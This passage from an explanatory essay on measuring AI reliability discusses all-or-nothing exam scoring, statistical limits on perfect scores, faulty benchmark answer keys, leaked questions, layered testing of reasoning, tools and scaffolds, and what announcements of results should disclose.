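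Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because a model must get all 16 answers right to pass a family. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families. The leading models passed far more than that, so their errors were concentrated in a minority of families, more like Model B's than Model A's.

The exam tests little mathematics. Only twelve questions, in three families, test general arithmetic. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, including 31% in which the model misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% in which it miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. The 85.8% is therefore not good evidence that the best models can't add.

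The questions are also not a representative sample of easy questions. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd, regardless of how often people ask such questions. Models would probably make fewer errors on a typical user's easy questions.

The choice of those five earlier models may have biased the ranking too. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one, GPT-5.5, from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam contains more questions that suit OpenAI's models, which had the two highest scores on single attempts. The effect could be small, and measuring it would require a set of questions chosen without any model's help.

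People also made mistakes. At least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, according to Faisal, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, several points below the best models. We can't tell from this average how many people would get 16 answers right in a row. The exam is still good evidence that the leading models occasionally fail on questions they can usually answer, which is easy to overlook when a score on single attempts is 97%.

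### What a perfect score rules out

A model that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them later. If its error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves plausible:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, a perfect score would happen less than 5% of the time. The short formula slightly overstates the limit for small tests, so this table uses the exact one:

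| Perfect score | Rules out error rates above |
|---|---|
| 20 out of 20 | 14% |
| 35 out of 35 | 8.2% |
| 220 out of 220 | 1.4% |
| 3,000 out of 3,000 | 0.1% |

Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, for example, solved all 220 problems in the comparison of long sums and products. On its own, that score is compatible with an error rate as high as 1.4%, and this limit applies only to the same mix of problems. The comparison had just 20 sums of a thousand digits, so a perfect score on those rules out only error rates above 14%.

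Repeated attempts at the same few problems are weaker evidence of reliability than the same number of attempts at different problems. Three models each scored 35 out of 35 in sanand0's multiplication test, which asked seven problems five times each. If the attempts at a problem always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to seven independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 8.2% to 35%.

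The statistics for Humanity's First Exam account for such grouping. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the researchers drew a new random sample of whole families 10,000 times and recalculated the score each time. The spread of those scores shows how much the result depends on which families were in the exam. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% is uncertain by roughly four or five points either way.

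Many published scores lack the information needed for such a calculation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes papers on AI agents for often reporting only pass@1, often basing it on a single run, and rarely stating the number of runs.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

A test of reliability needs an almost perfect answer key. If a model is wrong on 1% of questions and the key is wrong on another 1%, the model appears to fail twice as often as it does. Repeating the questions doesn't correct this, because the tester marks the same correct answers wrong every time.

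In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen established tests for errors. They gave each question to several models and examined by hand every question that any model got wrong. In one GSM8K problem, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer then divides 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls". A problem from SVAMP, another school test, states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the answer key gives 2. The researchers removed the unclear questions, corrected the wrong answers, and called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks.

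Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 of 300 GSM8K problems and corrected the answer to another. Faults in the benchmarks had caused 48% of the models' apparent errors on that sample and 77% on SVAMP. They may also have missed some faults, because they examined only questions on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key.

The models made an average of 10.1 apparent errors on the original GSM8K sample and 5.2 on the clean one. Only about five errors therefore came from the 27 faulty questions, so the models usually gave the printed answer even when it was wrong or the question made no sense. They may have guessed what the question was meant to ask, and may also have seen the answers in training.

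Models still made real errors on the cleaned benchmark. Out of 274 sound GSM8K problems, OpenAI's o1 got two wrong at its highest effort setting and GPT-4o got seven. These models date from 2024, so the counts are out of date. One of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors was on a question about a school trip, with 67 classrooms of 66 students and buses with six seats. The model correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there had been a remainder. When the researchers wrote similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, it made this mistake 20% of the time. On the original benchmark, an error like that would have been hard to tell from a mistake in the answer key.

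Arithmetic is the easiest subject to test with new questions and correct answers. A program can pick two random 20-digit numbers, which almost certainly don't appear together in any training text, and software with exact integer arithmetic can compute the answer. For word problems, testers have to write new questions or keep old ones secret. Google DeepMind published 112 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam and kept the other 432 private.

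When someone tests a company's model on secret questions, the company could record them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind has begun to address this with a trial of tests that run inside cryptographically secure environments. Until such methods are common, outsiders have to trust the company's promise not to keep the questions.

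### Adding one layer at a time

A reliable score still doesn't show where the success came from. To find out, a tester can keep the problems and the model fixed and allow one more kind of help in each round:

1. The model answers at once. The tester turns reasoning off and allows just enough tokens for the answer.
2. The model may also write out its reasoning, up to a stated number of tokens.
3. The model may also run Python.
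4. A scaffold runs the model many times and selects an answer, for instance by a vote of 25 attempts.
5. A person may also comment on the work. The person doesn't know the answers, follows written rules and keeps a record of every message.

Each problem should come in several close variants, as in Humanity's First Exam. For 47,323 × 19,223, a tester could swap the factors, remove the commas or turn the multiplication into a word problem about boxes and screws. Changing the digits is riskier, because it can add or remove close carries.

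The last two rounds need extra controls. A scaffold that makes 25 attempts uses about 25 times as many tokens as one attempt, so the tester should also run the model alone with the same number of tokens in one long attempt. Any comment from a person gives the model another chance to find its own mistake. The tester can measure that effect by sending "please check your answer" after every answer, right or wrong. It also helps to know how many problems the person would solve with Python and no model.

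Outsiders who can't rule out hidden reasoning or tools in a commercial model have to begin at the second or third round, or use an open model.

### How to read the gains

These invented figures show what such a test might produce for one model on 200 problems, with four attempts per problem in each round. In the last two rounds, an attempt is one complete run of the whole system.

| Invented example | Right on single attempts | Right on all four | Gained since last round | Lost since last round |
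|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 31% | 44 | – | – |
| With written reasoning | 74% | 118 | 78 | 4 |
| With Python | 88% | 160 | 50 | 8 |
| With a vote of 25 | 90% | 174 | 16 | 2 |
| With a person's comments | 94% | 182 | 9 | 1 |

The network alone is reliable on 44 problems, or 22%. Someone who saw only the finished system's results would put the figure at 91%, while someone who saw only the immediate answers might conclude that the model can't do arithmetic.

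Python brings a net gain of 42 problems (50 gains and 8 losses). The losses are worth examining because the model may have written faulty programs for sums it could already do. The vote raises single-attempt accuracy by only two points but makes 14 more problems reliable, because it mainly helps with problems the model already gets right most of the time.

The tester can judge whether a gain could be luck by looking only at the problems whose results changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies a standard method, the McNemar test, to tasks that an agent solves on every run. If a layer made no difference, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Ten fair coin tosses split 9 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 2% of the time. The person's comments therefore probably helped, but the evidence is much weaker than for Python, where chance would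 almost never produce a split of 50 to 8.

The gains depend on the order in which the layers are added, so they should not be read as each layer's share of the success. This test adds reasoning before Python, so every problem that either could have solved is counted as a gain from reasoning. In the opposite order, Python would seem more important. To measure how much a system depends on a layer, a tester should also remove that layer from the complete system and count the problems it then fails.

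A real test from September 2026 shows how strongly the layers can interact. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, which involve no mathematics. One lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and the other preserves its hidden reasoning between requests:

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Scaffold with notes | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
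|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 points with notes alone, but only 0.2 points with preserved reasoning. The value of extra reasoning depends on what the scaffold does with it, so neither figure applies in general. All four cases used the same model, so a critic who cited 38.6% and a company that cited 98.6% could both be accurate while giving opposite impressions of it.

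### What an announcement should disclose

Few companies will run every round of such a test before an announcement, but they can publish enough for others to see which layers were present. Epoch AI does much of this for FrontierMath. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full prompt, the versions of the software the model can use, the token limit and a record of corrections to the questions. It also discloses OpenAI's funding and access. Most of the problems are private, but readers can see complete logs for some of the public ones.

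An announcement of a mathematical result should name the exact model and its settings, and disclose:

- The prompts, word for word, including general advice on method and every later message from a person.
- The number of attempts at each problem, and whether the score is an average, a vote or the best of several runs.
- The failures, with a list of every problem the system tried.
- The tools, with a log of the calls, and any code that people wrote for the task.
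- The compute, in tokens, agents, hours or money, including the runs that led nowhere.
- The selection, meaning who or what chose the problems, picked the answers to submit and decided which results to publish.
- The human edits, with the system's original output beside the published version so that readers can see whether a person corrected a comma or repaired the proof.

Outsiders can't check most of these statements unless they have the logs or can run the system themselves. First Proof's June round, in which the organisers controlled every query, therefore provides stronger evidence than a company's description of its own work. But even an unverified list is useful, because a company that replaces "limited human supervision" with "two people sent 14 messages, all printed below" has committed itself to a claim that a log could disprove.
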